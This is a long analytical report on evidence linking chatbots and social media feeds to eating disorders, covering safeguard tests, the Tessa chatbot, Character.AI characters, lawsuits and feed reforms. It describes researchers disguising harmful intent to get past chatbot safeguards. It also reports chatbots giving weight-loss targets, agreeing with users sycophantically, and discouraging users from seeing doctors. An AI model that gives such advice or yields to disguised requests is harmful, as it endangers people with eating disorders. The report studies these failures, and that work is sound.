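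Chatbots do worst when researchers try to defeat their safeguards. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a study in which Annika Schoene, Cansu Canca and colleagues held hundreds of conversations with eight chatbots about 16 conditions. The researchers sometimes stated a harmful intention openly and sometimes hid it, for instance by posing as a novelist. Most of the chatbots' safeguards worked for suicide and self-harm but failed on other subjects, even when the fictional user was a child.

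The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions, while Claude was the safest overall. The article gives no separate rate for eating disorders, though Canca said that some models were guarded about gambling or insomnia and "quite forthcoming" about eating disorders. The 81% figure measures how easily a determined user can get past the safeguards. It is weak evidence of how the chatbots answer someone who asks an ordinary question in good faith. But people with eating disorders do sometimes disguise what they want, so tests with ordinary questions and tests with disguised ones are both relevant.

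Only one of these studies involved real patients. Winecoff and Klyman describe a ten-day field study by Choi and colleagues, in which people with eating disorders used a chatbot designed to help them manage their illness. Participants valued being able to talk without being judged, but the chatbot sometimes encouraged impulsive reactions, drew attention to weight or supported dieting. They also reported trusting it a great deal, which makes bad replies more dangerous because people are less likely to question them. Ten days is too short to learn whether anyone's illness got worse, and people may treat a chatbot supplied by researchers differently from one they found themselves.

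The other tests measure replies to questions that researchers chose, and no one relied on the advice. The rate of bad replies in daily use is therefore unknown. At the rates Pucci and colleagues found for neutral prompts, a woman who asked 50 ordinary questions about food in a month would get about two unsafe replies from Qwen, or about 15 from Gemma. Researchers can't learn from grading text whether two or 15 such replies would change how she eats.

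Like audits of feeds, these tests date quickly. Companies have already replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models.

### Is optimising for engagement to blame?

None of these tests shows that chatbots give unsafe answers because developers train them to win approval or keep people talking. To show that, researchers would need to change only how a model is trained, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. These tests used finished models and varied only the prompts, the profiles or the conversation.

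Some results do fit the theory. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test, 47% of the harmful replies across all three themes ended with an offer to do more, such as drawing up a more personal diet plan. Such an offer could keep a user talking, but a model trained only to be helpful might make it too. The figure would be more informative if we also knew how often harmless replies ended with such an offer. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that a model trying to be helpful "usually wants to agree with the user". She has seen a lot of these conversations, but mPACT wasn't designed to test her explanation.

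Other results point towards missing context and stereotypes. The models in the study by Wang and colleagues became more careful once a profile signalled an eating disorder. If their answers mainly reflected a tendency to please, they should have changed little, since the request was the same. The gap between thin and heavier users looks more like an assumption about who gets eating disorders, which models could easily have picked up from their training text. This evidence isn't decisive, because developers also train models to be cautious when they detect signs of illness, and that training could hide a tendency to please in these cases.

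A chatbot can make this kind of mistake without being trained on ratings. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Winecoff and Klyman about an early version of a rule-based chatbot she had worked on. It asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and responded warmly to whatever they wrote. When some users named visible signs of their own thinness, the chatbot praised those too, because its designers hadn't foreseen such answers.

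Neglect may also explain much of the problem. According to Northeastern University's article, ChatGPT gained more safeguards on suicide and self-harm after several lawsuits, while protection on most other conditions lagged behind. A general drive for engagement can't fully explain such uneven protection within one company's model.

Two fairly cheap experiments would help distinguish these explanations. A developer could ask a model the same eating disorder questions before and after training it on users' ratings, and check whether unsafe replies become more common. Outside researchers could ask a model whether a certain diet plan would be safe for someone with anorexia, then have a user with anorexia request that plan in a new conversation. If the model rates the plan unsafe but still supplies it, the cause is agreeableness rather than missing knowledge. If it rates the plan safe, the knowledge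 is missing, and making the model less agreeable would not fix that.

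## Documented cases involving chatbots and feeds

People in real incidents might act on a chatbot's advice, whereas nobody does in most tests. Lawsuits can also reveal company documents that researchers would otherwise never see. But incidents become public because someone was alarmed enough to report them or angry enough to sue, so they are a poor guide to how often harm happens. The best-documented chatbot failure, Tessa, also has little to do with engagement.

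### Tessa and its trial

Tessa was a chatbot that psychologists built to help prevent eating disorders. It was based on Student Bodies, an online course in cognitive behavioural techniques that worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. According to MDedge, a medical news site, moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made the course too expensive to offer widely. The psychologists hoped a chatbot could provide some of that encouragement.

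*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa worked. The chatbot took women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as the thin ideal, exercise and bingeing. The researchers wrote the replies in advance. Software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, classified users' messages as positive, negative or unclear and helped pick a reply.

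Prewritten replies can still go badly wrong, and Tessa's included misplaced praise of the kind Fitzsimmons-Craft described to Winecoff and Klyman. The team found such replies by reading the transcripts every month, and replaced much of the enthusiastic wording with neutral wording. Users sent 52,129 comments, about half of them after most of these changes, and the team found only minor errors in that half. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months.

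*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because AI helped choose its replies, and cites the chatbot's inappropriate replies as evidence. Those replies are weak evidence, because a chatbot that sends stock praise whatever the user writes will sometimes praise the wrong thing, and the team's remedy was to use the tone-detecting AI more. For safety, it matters more that Tessa could only send sentences a person had written.

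Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues tested this version in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They gave 352 women at high risk of an eating disorder access to Tessa and put another 348 on a waiting list.

| Outcome, compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | 0.20 standard deviations better | 0.19 better |
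| Internalisation of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | 0.29 better | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of not having an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The benefit for weight and shape concerns is about as large as the harm from the pro-anorexia videos in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment, and it lasted for months. The odds in the last row can make the effect look larger than it is. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had no eating disorder at six months, a hypothetical figure, their odds would be 4 to 1. Odds 2.13 times as high would be 8.5 to 1, or about 89% of women. Across the confidence interval (1.26 to 3.59), the percentage would range from 83% to 93%. On that assumption, Tessa might have prevented anywhere from a few cases to more than ten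 per hundred women.

The eating disorders charity NEDA helped to fund the trial. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on its board, called the trial's structure "very preliminary". She told MDedge that a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Tessa works better than other kinds of help. Women on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing, which may affect how they answer questionnaires.

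The researchers excluded women who already appeared to have an eating disorder and told them where to find treatment. Yet NEDA planned to offer Tessa on its website to people who screened positive for an eating disorder and to those at high risk. The trial provided no evidence about the first group, whom bad advice could hurt most.

### How Tessa came to give diet advice

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In 2022, Cass upgraded its system and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could write replies that no psychologist had seen. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

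Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, made the first known complaint in October 2022, sending in screenshots of Tessa's advice to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said the wording came from the prewritten text, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA flagged another unsuitable reply in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

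On 31 March 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years and would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. She later said these were two separate decisions and that NEDA had never meant to suggest a chatbot could provide the same human connection. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered tips on healthy eating and, when she asked for more detail, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and limits on how much to eat. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

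*Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, describes the withdrawal as almost immediate. That is true counting from the announcement about the helpline, but Ostroff had complained seven months before the shutdown.

Nothing in the record suggests that anyone had tuned Tessa to hold users' attention. Cass ran it for NEDA free of charge, and the course had eight sessions. The generative model may have learned in training to agree with people, but that probably doesn't explain its advice to Maxwell, who by her account had not asked for help losing weight. More probably, the model gave her the same advice that most health websites give most people. Winecoff and Klyman's specialists included this kind of general health advice in their list of risks.

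The supplier had in effect replaced part of a tested product with an untested one, so the trial was little guide to the safety of the version of Tessa that people used in May 2023. The researchers had spent about ten hours a month reading the transcripts, and if someone had read them regularly after the upgrade, they might well have found the fault before Maxwell did.

The case is clearer evidence of dangerous advice than of harm. Maxwell recognised the advice as dangerous, and it isn't publicly known how many other people received similar advice or what they did with it. The failure also doesn't count against prewritten chatbots in general, and researchers have continued to test them. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested one with patients waiting for treatment.

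### Pro-anorexia characters on Character.AI

Unlike Tessa, which was meant to prevent eating disorders, some chatbots on Character.AI were created to promote them. The service lets users create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to, and the news site Futurism reported in November 2024 that it was hosting pro-anorexia characters. Frances and his co-author, summarising the findings in Psychiatric Times, write that there were dozens of these characters, many of them posing as wellness or weight-loss coaches. They recommended extreme dieting, encouraged excessive exercise and romanticised the illness. One told a user that doctors knew nothing about eating disorders, adding, "I can fix you, you just have to trust me."

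Pro-anorexia websites existed long before chatbots, but unlike a web page, a chatbot character can respond when a user starts to have doubts. If she says she is thinking of seeing a doctor, it can immediately argue against going.

Frances and his co-author blame engagement, which they call the highest priority of chatbot programming, and write that Character.AI causes the most harm. Futurism's findings do not establish either claim. A company that wants people to come back has a reason to host as many characters as possible and moderate them lightly, so the incentive may have played some part. But the characters' replies depended heavily on the instructions their creators wrote. A coach character that demands obedience is also not sycophantic in the usual sense, although it may be giving the user what she came for. To judge the harm, outsiders would need to know how many people talked to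 these characters, for how long, and whether Character.AI recommended the characters or users had to search for them.

In October 2025, after families sued over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This should protect the youngest users if the age checks work. However, it does not protect people whose eating disorders begin at 18 or later, who account for just over half of cases according to Solmi and colleagues.

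### What clinicians and patients report

Several clinics said in 2026 that they were seeing effects of chatbots in their patients. *Parents may not know* (2026), from the American treatment provider Eating Recovery Center, relays psychologists' warning that children are using chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach". In DB Recovery Resources' *AI can reinforce eating disorders*, clinicians at Castle Craig describe a growing number of women whose disordered behaviour AI tools had actively reinforced, and call for regulation. Chatterjee and Rascoe's NPR story *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (6 December 2026) also raises the possibility that such advice is making people's eating disorders worse.

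Clinicians can notice new habits among their patients and may hear things that patients hide from their families. But more patients will mention chatbots every year simply because more people use them. Suppose a clinic treats 100 people a year, and the share of young people who ask chatbots about food rises from 10% to 40%. Even if chatbots had no effect on eating disorders, the number of patients who had asked one about food would rise from about 10 to 40. The increase would probably be larger, because people with eating disorders are more likely to ask about food in the first place.

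Clinicians' impressions could also understate the problem, because patients who don't notice bad advice won't report it to a therapist. In the ten-day study by Choi and colleagues, none of the 26 patients questioned any of the chatbot's mistakes, according to Psychiatric Times.

A chatbot conversation leaves a dated record of both sides, so a careful case report could provide much better evidence than an impression. With the patient's consent, a clinician could compare the conversations with her medical notes to check whether she was already restricting food before she first asked about it, whether the chatbot introduced ideas she had not raised, and whether she acted on them.

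Frances and his co-author go further, advising clinicians to put harmful influence from chatbots or social media at the top of the list of possible explanations whenever an eating disorder begins or gets worse. Asking every patient about chatbots takes a minute and seems sensible, but treating chatbots as the most likely cause goes beyond the evidence and could draw attention away from bullying, bereavement or a diet started on a doctor's advice.

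Lawsuits may eventually make more chatbot conversations public. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers one suit against OpenAI, but it concerns advice on mental health treatment rather than eating. The lawsuits most directly relevant to body image are about feeds.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. Half was compensation and half was punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

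Kaley began using YouTube at six. She began using Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), or at nine, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. She testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia while constantly comparing herself with others and using beauty filters. Her lawyers unrolled a 35-foot collage of her Instagram selfies, many of them filtered, in front of Mark Zuckerberg.

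She also testified that she did not have the feelings behind her body dysmorphia diagnosis before she began using social media and filters. This timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because body dysmorphic disorder usually begins in adolescence. Most people who develop it would have felt fine about their looks at nine, with or without Instagram.

The companies pointed to abuse at home, trouble at school and learning disabilities. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Victoria Burke, a therapist who treated her in 2019, testified that what happened on social media could "make or break her mood". Both statements could be true, since social media can worsen an illness without having caused it.

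The jury did not rule on body image. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.", and whether its failure to warn her was too. Neither question specified the harm, and the form did not mention body dysmorphia or filters. A juror who thought Instagram deepened Kaley's depression but did not affect how she saw her body could have answered yes to both. The verdict is therefore not a finding that Instagram causes body dysmorphia. Kaley's case was also not about an eating disorder.

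The jury's instructions make the verdict even less relevant to the research on dieting videos. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers sued over design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and filters. In a pretrial order, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) left Meta free to argue that the posts Kaley viewed had caused her injuries, but held that she had evidence against features that drew users into compulsive viewing. According to AEI (2026), a think tank critical of the verdict, jurors were told that the companies could be liable only for harm caused by a feature or activity that was part of the platforms' design or operation.

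Most experiments on body image test the effect of content rather than format. Blackburn and Hogg, for example, changed what women watched and kept the format the same. Kaley should have lost her case if idealised bodies in other people's posts had been the only cause of her distress.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied a new trial to Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She found the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from lawyers on Kaley's side. That wording means only that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict.

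Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube had also appealed by 15 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Both appeals appeared to still be pending in early December. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, Goldman (2026) expects the arguments to cover who or what caused Kaley's injuries, whether product liability law applies to an online service, and how far Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech protect the companies. A higher court could overturn the verdict on legal grounds without deciding whether Instagram harmed her.

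### Two eating disorder claims that no jury decided

A trial that opened in the same court in late October dealt more directly with eating disorders. The plaintiffs were two teenagers, S.J., 16, of Illinois, and K.D.B., 18, of Mississippi. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that they blamed the design of social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) uses the looser term "disordered eating" for K.D.B.'s claim, so it is unclear whether both had a diagnosis. The teenagers said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine, and that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had made their use compulsive.

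Both teenagers had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. S.J. settled with Meta a few days before the trial, and K.D.B.'s lawyers announced a settlement with Meta on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. On 2 November, lawyers for both announced settlements with Snap as well. That left no defendants, so no jury ruled on whether social media had caused or worsened the teenagers' eating disorders.

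A settlement doesn't show that the company was at fault or that the plaintiff had a weak case. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30% chance of losing $6 million and expects to spend $2 million on the trial. Going to court would cost it $3.8 million on average, while the plaintiff could expect to win at most $1.8 million. Any payment between those two sums leaves both better off on average, whatever caused the illness. A company facing thousands of similar claims has another reason to settle, because a second defeat would make all the others more expensive to settle.

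The few cases that reach a verdict are also a skewed sample. The Daily Journal reports that R.K.C., a Florida boy whose case was due to follow Kaley's, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without payment days before jury selection. The first school district due for trial settled with every company. Because both sides choose which cases to fight, the share of plaintiffs who win in court does not indicate what share social media harmed.

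### Proof in court and proof in science

A lawsuit can still show things that a survey can't. Kaley's account describes a possible path from filters and comparison to distress over her looks, in enough detail for researchers to test. According to an internal Meta document shown to the jury, the company had to attract children as "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". Another internal document showed that users aged 11 were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13.

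Zuckerberg asked the court why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. This repeats the argument that companies have a commercial reason to avoid making users miserable. The memo about 11-year-olds measures whether children returned, not how they felt when they did, so it doesn't settle the question.

Documents are most useful as evidence of what a company knew. Even on that point, the question on the verdict form was whether Meta knew "or should it reasonably have known" that Instagram was dangerous for minors, so a yes does not establish that anyone at Meta actually knew. The jurors also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". California sets a higher standard of proof for that finding, but the finding concerns how the companies behaved, not what made Kaley ill.

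Cases can't show how common the harm is. Michigan Public counted about 2,000 related lawsuits at the time of the verdict, but people who used Instagram happily don't sue, and most people who feel it hurt them don't either. A single case also can't show what would have happened otherwise, because no one can observe how Kaley would have fared with the same family and school but without Instagram.

Courts and scientists also use different standards of proof. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and in California only nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. Kaley's jury wasn't unanimous. A "substantial factor" has to be more than trivial, but it needn't be the main cause. Scientists generally want a result that chance would rarely produce and that other teams can replicate. They can also leave a question open for years, while a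 jury has to answer it by the end of the trial.

It would be a mistake to think that the court's standard is simply the easier one to meet. Let *R* be the risk of an illness among people with some exposure, divided by the risk among similar people without it. If the exposure only ever adds new cases, the chance that it caused any one exposed person's illness is:

chance = (*R* − 1)/*R*

In this invented example, 2 in every 100 girls become ill without the exposure.

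| Ill per 100 exposed girls | *R* | Extra cases per 100,000 exposed girls | Chance that exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 400 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4,000 | 67% |

If an exposure raised the risk by half and caused 1,000 extra cases for every 100,000 girls, it would be a serious public health problem. But each girl who became ill would have only a one-in-three chance of being one of the extra cases, so none could show from these numbers alone that the exposure had probably caused her illness. A regulator who waited for plaintiffs to win in court could miss the problem.

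A jury may also be convinced by one person's history when no one has a reliable estimate of *R*, as is true for feeds and eating disorders. Details of that history can rightly change the odds that an app caused the illness, for instance if a girl's symptoms began the week she joined the app and eased each time she left it. The formula also leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but got worse because of the exposure. Their cases might well meet the "substantial factor" test, which is one reason a court can hold a company responsible without finding that it caused the illness in the first place.

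### Do these verdicts punish lawful speech?

Some critics of the Los Angeles verdict have no sympathy for Meta but think the legal theory is dangerous. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted or harmed. He concludes that these features matter only because of the content they deliver, so a company that pays damages for its design is really paying for its users' lawful posts. Goldman, a law professor, calls the line between design and publishing other people's content "illusory".

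The paint example shows that content is necessary for harm, but design can still affect how much harmful content people see. In the invented feed described earlier, the share of the feed about bodies rose from 3% to 30% because of how the software responded to pauses, even though the available posts stayed the same. If harm depends on how many such posts someone sees, the ranking rule and the posts both contribute to it.

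The critics' argument about how companies will respond is stronger. A platform facing the risk of lawsuits over eating disorders can reduce it most easily by showing everyone fewer posts about food, weight and bodies. That would remove some pro-anorexia videos and a lot of recovery advice, and software already struggles to tell the two apart. Goldman points out that people who benefit from social media were not represented in the trial, and that some evidence suggested social media had helped Kaley cope with her trauma. The theory could also extend to features that few people would call addictive. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* notes as a cause for concern that a New Mexico case against Meta, decided the day before Kaley's, also implicated encrypted messaging.

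The objection matters more for some features than others. If a court made Instagram stop playing videos automatically, every post would still be available. Penalties for recommending too many posts about bodies come much closer to regulating speech, because someone has to decide which posts count. The objection is weakest for beauty filters, at least when a girl uses one to narrow her own face, because no one else's post is involved. Filters were also the part of Kaley's case most closely tied to her body image, but the jury did not have to say whether they had harmed her.

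## Proposed changes to feeds

Platforms trying to protect people at risk can change how they rank posts, which posts they allow or how much control users have. Companies and governments have adopted versions of all three, but hardly anyone has published data on whether they improve body image or eating disorder symptoms. The evidence is limited, and most of it is about what people see after a change.

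### Giving less weight to watch time

In the earlier example based on X's reported weights, a stranger's weight-loss video outranked a friend's holiday photo, with a score of 0.09 to the photo's 0.05, mostly because the user would probably look at the video for 20 seconds. If X halved the weight on viewing time, the video would still rank higher, with 0.05 to the photo's 0.04. The photo would come first only if X cut the weight to less than a third. A platform may therefore have to change its ranking a lot to alter what one vulnerable user sees, and this would change everyone else's feed too.

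In the donated TikTok records, patients received more dieting videos than healthy people, and likes and comments probably can't explain the size of the gap. This suggests that relying less on watch time could help. A feed that relied on likes and comments would probably narrow the gap, though it would have far less data to work with. X, by contrast, has apparently added the time users linger on posts to its ranking formula since 2023.

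### Asking users what they want

Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's ranking picked for them. When the researchers ordered tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. That drawback could be serious for someone with anorexia who sincerely asks for posts that keep her ill.

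*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, would let people build a feed from subjects and accounts they choose. Users could then leave out dieting and fitness. The best time to choose is probably when they are well, since one woman Parnell and colleagues interviewed implied that she could mute and block things only in a healthy state of mind. A platform could let users block a subject immediately but make them wait a few days to unblock it.

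Moehring and colleagues recommend long-running experiments in which some users keep the old ranking, so that slow effects have time to appear. Without such experiments, a company can learn whether people say they like a new feed, but not whether it has made them better off six months later.

### Limiting repetition

One post about a gym routine is harmless to most people, but seeing hundreds may not be. Under its settlement with US states, Meta must interrupt teenagers' repeated exposure to what the agreement calls "Sensitive Aggregate Content", PPC Land reports. This covers discussion of nutrition, personal weight and fitness achievements, muscular physiques, non-invasive cosmetic procedures, commonly idealised body parts, and personal experience of mental distress. Meta says Instagram already does this, and Facebook must do so by late February 2027.

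The effect of a limit depends on where the company sets it. In Meta's own study, body-focused and related posts made up 10.5% of the posts seen by teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of those seen by other teenagers. A cap of 10% would change nothing for anyone already below that level, while a cap of 3.3% would reduce the first group's average by at least two-thirds. Either cap would require software that can recognise these posts, but Meta's existing tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in that study.

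A cap suits permitted posts better than openly pro-eating-disorder posts. In the Melbourne team's 2026 records, openly pro-eating-disorder posts made up 1.2% of the average patient's feed, so capping them at 10% of the feed would have affected hardly anyone.

In late 2023, YouTube announced limits on repeatedly recommending videos about body types and weight to American teenagers. After the announcement, the share of YouTube recommendations that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found harmful fell from one in three to one in nine, but the timing doesn't show that the limits caused the fall.

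### Feeds without personal profiling

A feed that shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, doesn't choose posts based on how long she pauses on them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Under its settlement, Meta must give American teenagers the option of a chronological home feed by late December 2026. It must offer the switch within ten days of identifying a new teenage account, then every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer. A supervising parent can also turn on the chronological feed, and the teenager then needs the parent's approval to switch back.

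Rosenblat told Jackson that making the feed optional was a mistake because few people change default settings. She added that users tend to dislike chronological feeds and that the requirement covers only the home feed. If 5% of vulnerable teenagers switched and saw half as many body-focused posts, the average number seen by all vulnerable teenagers would fall by only 2.5%.

A chronological feed could make things worse for some users. Suppose body-focused posts make up 30% of a girl's personalised feed. Switching might reduce that to 5% if she mostly follows school friends, but raise it to 50% if she follows a lot of fitness models. In the 2020 research on Facebook and Instagram, people given chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps. Spending less time there might benefit some users, but it also gives companies a reason not to make such feeds the default.

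### Removing posts and banning hashtags

The big platforms forbid content that promotes eating disorders, but people who want to share it find ways around the rules. When Instagram restricted searches for some pro-eating-disorder hashtags, users changed the spellings, which grew more complex over time. Research by Chancellor and colleagues, cited by Winecoff and Klyman, found that people who adopted the new spellings participated more and endorsed the harmful material more.

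This doesn't show that the ban made anyone more committed, because people who take the trouble to learn a new spelling were probably more committed to begin with. The ban may also have kept casual users from coming across the posts, and a study of people who got round it would miss that benefit. But it clearly failed to stop the people at the centre of these communities, who may be the most ill.

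A hashtag ban like TikTok's on #SkinnyTok, a tag often attached to posts promoting extreme thinness, makes posts harder to find by searching for the tag, but the feed can still recommend them. *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void* (Little, 2025) describes a video that the Media Matters test account received after the ban. Its creator asked for weight-loss "partners", and many of the more than 1,100 comments came from people who wanted to join.

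Moderation may work better against some other material. Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, describe an earlier audit that found no misinformation about weight loss in 600 videos shown to five TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old girls. They suggest that either TikTok's moderation or the audit's design may explain this.

Removing too many posts about eating disorders also does harm. Winecoff and Klyman cite work by Feuston and colleagues in which people whose posts were taken down described losing community and autonomy, and feeling erased. Some of the posts were meant for support or self-reflection, and losing them could make recovery harder.

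### Detecting what keywords miss

Software that analyses the whole video can find posts that can't be identified by their hashtags. Chu and colleagues developed BigTokDetect, which combines images, on-screen text, sound and data about users' behaviour to detect videos promoting an obsession with muscularity, according to Griffiths and colleagues. Such videos often get past keyword filters. Most research on feeds has overlooked the boys and men who are likely to see these videos.

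Even fairly accurate software makes a lot of mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1% of the videos in a patient's feed promote eating disorders, and the software flags 90% of those but also 5% of all other videos. Out of 10,000 videos, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 495 others, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. Many of the wrongly flagged videos would probably be about recovery, since those most resemble the harmful ones. This error rate might be acceptable if the platform merely recommended flagged videos less often, but the flags would be a poor basis for deleting videos.

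### Stricter accounts for teenagers

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which have protective settings by default, in September 2024. In October 2025 it aligned the accounts' content filter with the standard for PG-13 films. Teenagers don't have to turn these protections on themselves, but the protections depend on the company correctly identifying which users are teenagers and which posts to filter.

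Eltaher and colleagues tested whether stating a younger age protects users from harmful videos. They ran accounts registered as 13 and 18 years old on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and judged 3,000 videos by hand. Harmful videos appeared sooner and more often on the younger accounts. On YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to these accounts during passive scrolling were harmful, compared with about 8% for the older accounts.

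Feeds can diverge by chance, so this doesn't prove that YouTube treats younger users worse. But there was no sign that the younger accounts were safer, and Xue and colleagues found very little difference by age on TikTok. Both teams studied harmful content in general and published before Instagram adopted the PG-13 standard.

### What users can do themselves

Most apps let people mark a post "not interested", block an account or reset the feed. Griffiths and colleagues recommend trying these controls but say that researchers haven't yet validated them and that unwanted recommendations may return. They think just not liking harmful videos is unlikely to change much, because the feed also responds to watch time. TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos after someone presses "Not interested", according to Loupia's French news article *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok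 enferme ses utilisateurs* (2026). Some of the women Parnell and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble controlling their feeds.

A feed control can work even if the user notices no improvement. In the invented feed from earlier, a user's pauses multiplied the odds of a body-focused post by 1.3 at each update, which raised the share of these posts from 3% to 30% in ten updates. Suppose she also presses "not interested" at each update, and this cuts the odds by 20% each time. Together, the two effects multiply the odds by 1.04, so the share rises only to about 4%. Because it still rose, she might conclude that the button did nothing, although it prevented most of the increase. Only a comparison with similar users who didn't press the button could show its effect.

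Resetting the feed deletes what the system has learned but doesn't change what catches her eye. If she kept pausing on body-focused posts as before, their share would return to 30% after another ten updates.

Other tools work outside the platform. Choi and colleagues built FoodCensor, which hides food content that people haven't looked for and asks them to reflect when they search for it. In a three-week test, 22 people with bulimia or binge eating disorder became more aware of their viewing habits, though this doesn't show that their symptoms improved. Winecoff and Klyman cite a finding from the same research that vulnerable users often expect food content to help them, which supports asking them to reflect when they search.

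Teaching people how feeds work is another option. Griffiths and colleagues cite research by Ladwig and colleagues suggesting that brief training about social media can reduce eating disorder risk and improve body image among frequent users. Such training is cheap and doesn't need the platforms' cooperation. But several of the women interviewed already understood their feeds and still struggled to look away, so an explanation alone may do little for people who are ill.

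### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

The largest set of required changes comes from Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, which a federal court entered as a judgment on 26 August 2026. Meta denied liability but will pay up to about $17.2 billion over ten years, some of it for youth mental health programmes. In Massachusetts, the money will help train medical providers on media use and body dysmorphia, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta*. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, Florida and New Mexico are outside the settlement, and Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts".

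Besides the ban on cosmetic procedure filters, these terms bear most directly on what teenagers see and how long they spend looking.

| Change for users under 18 | How it applies | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological home feed | A teenager or parent has to choose it | Late December 2026 |
| Pauses at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | On by default | Late December 2026 |
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook | On by default, and only a parent can relax it | Late February 2027 |
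| Hidden like counts | On by default, and only a parent can change it | Late February 2027 |
| Interruptions to runs of sensitive posts | Meta applies them | Already on Instagram, according to Meta; late February 2027 on Facebook |

Instagram and Facebook must also notify supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to eating disorders. This could help a family notice an illness early, but it could also frighten a teenager out of looking for help, since someone searching for treatment may use the same words.

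There is some evidence on two of these terms. Hiding like counts made little difference when Meta tried it. In the trial by Thai and colleagues, students limited to one hour a day across all social media felt slightly better about their looks. Meta's limit is looser, at two hours a day for its own apps, and excludes messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer. A teenager who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram and 90 on TikTok could continue without reaching it.

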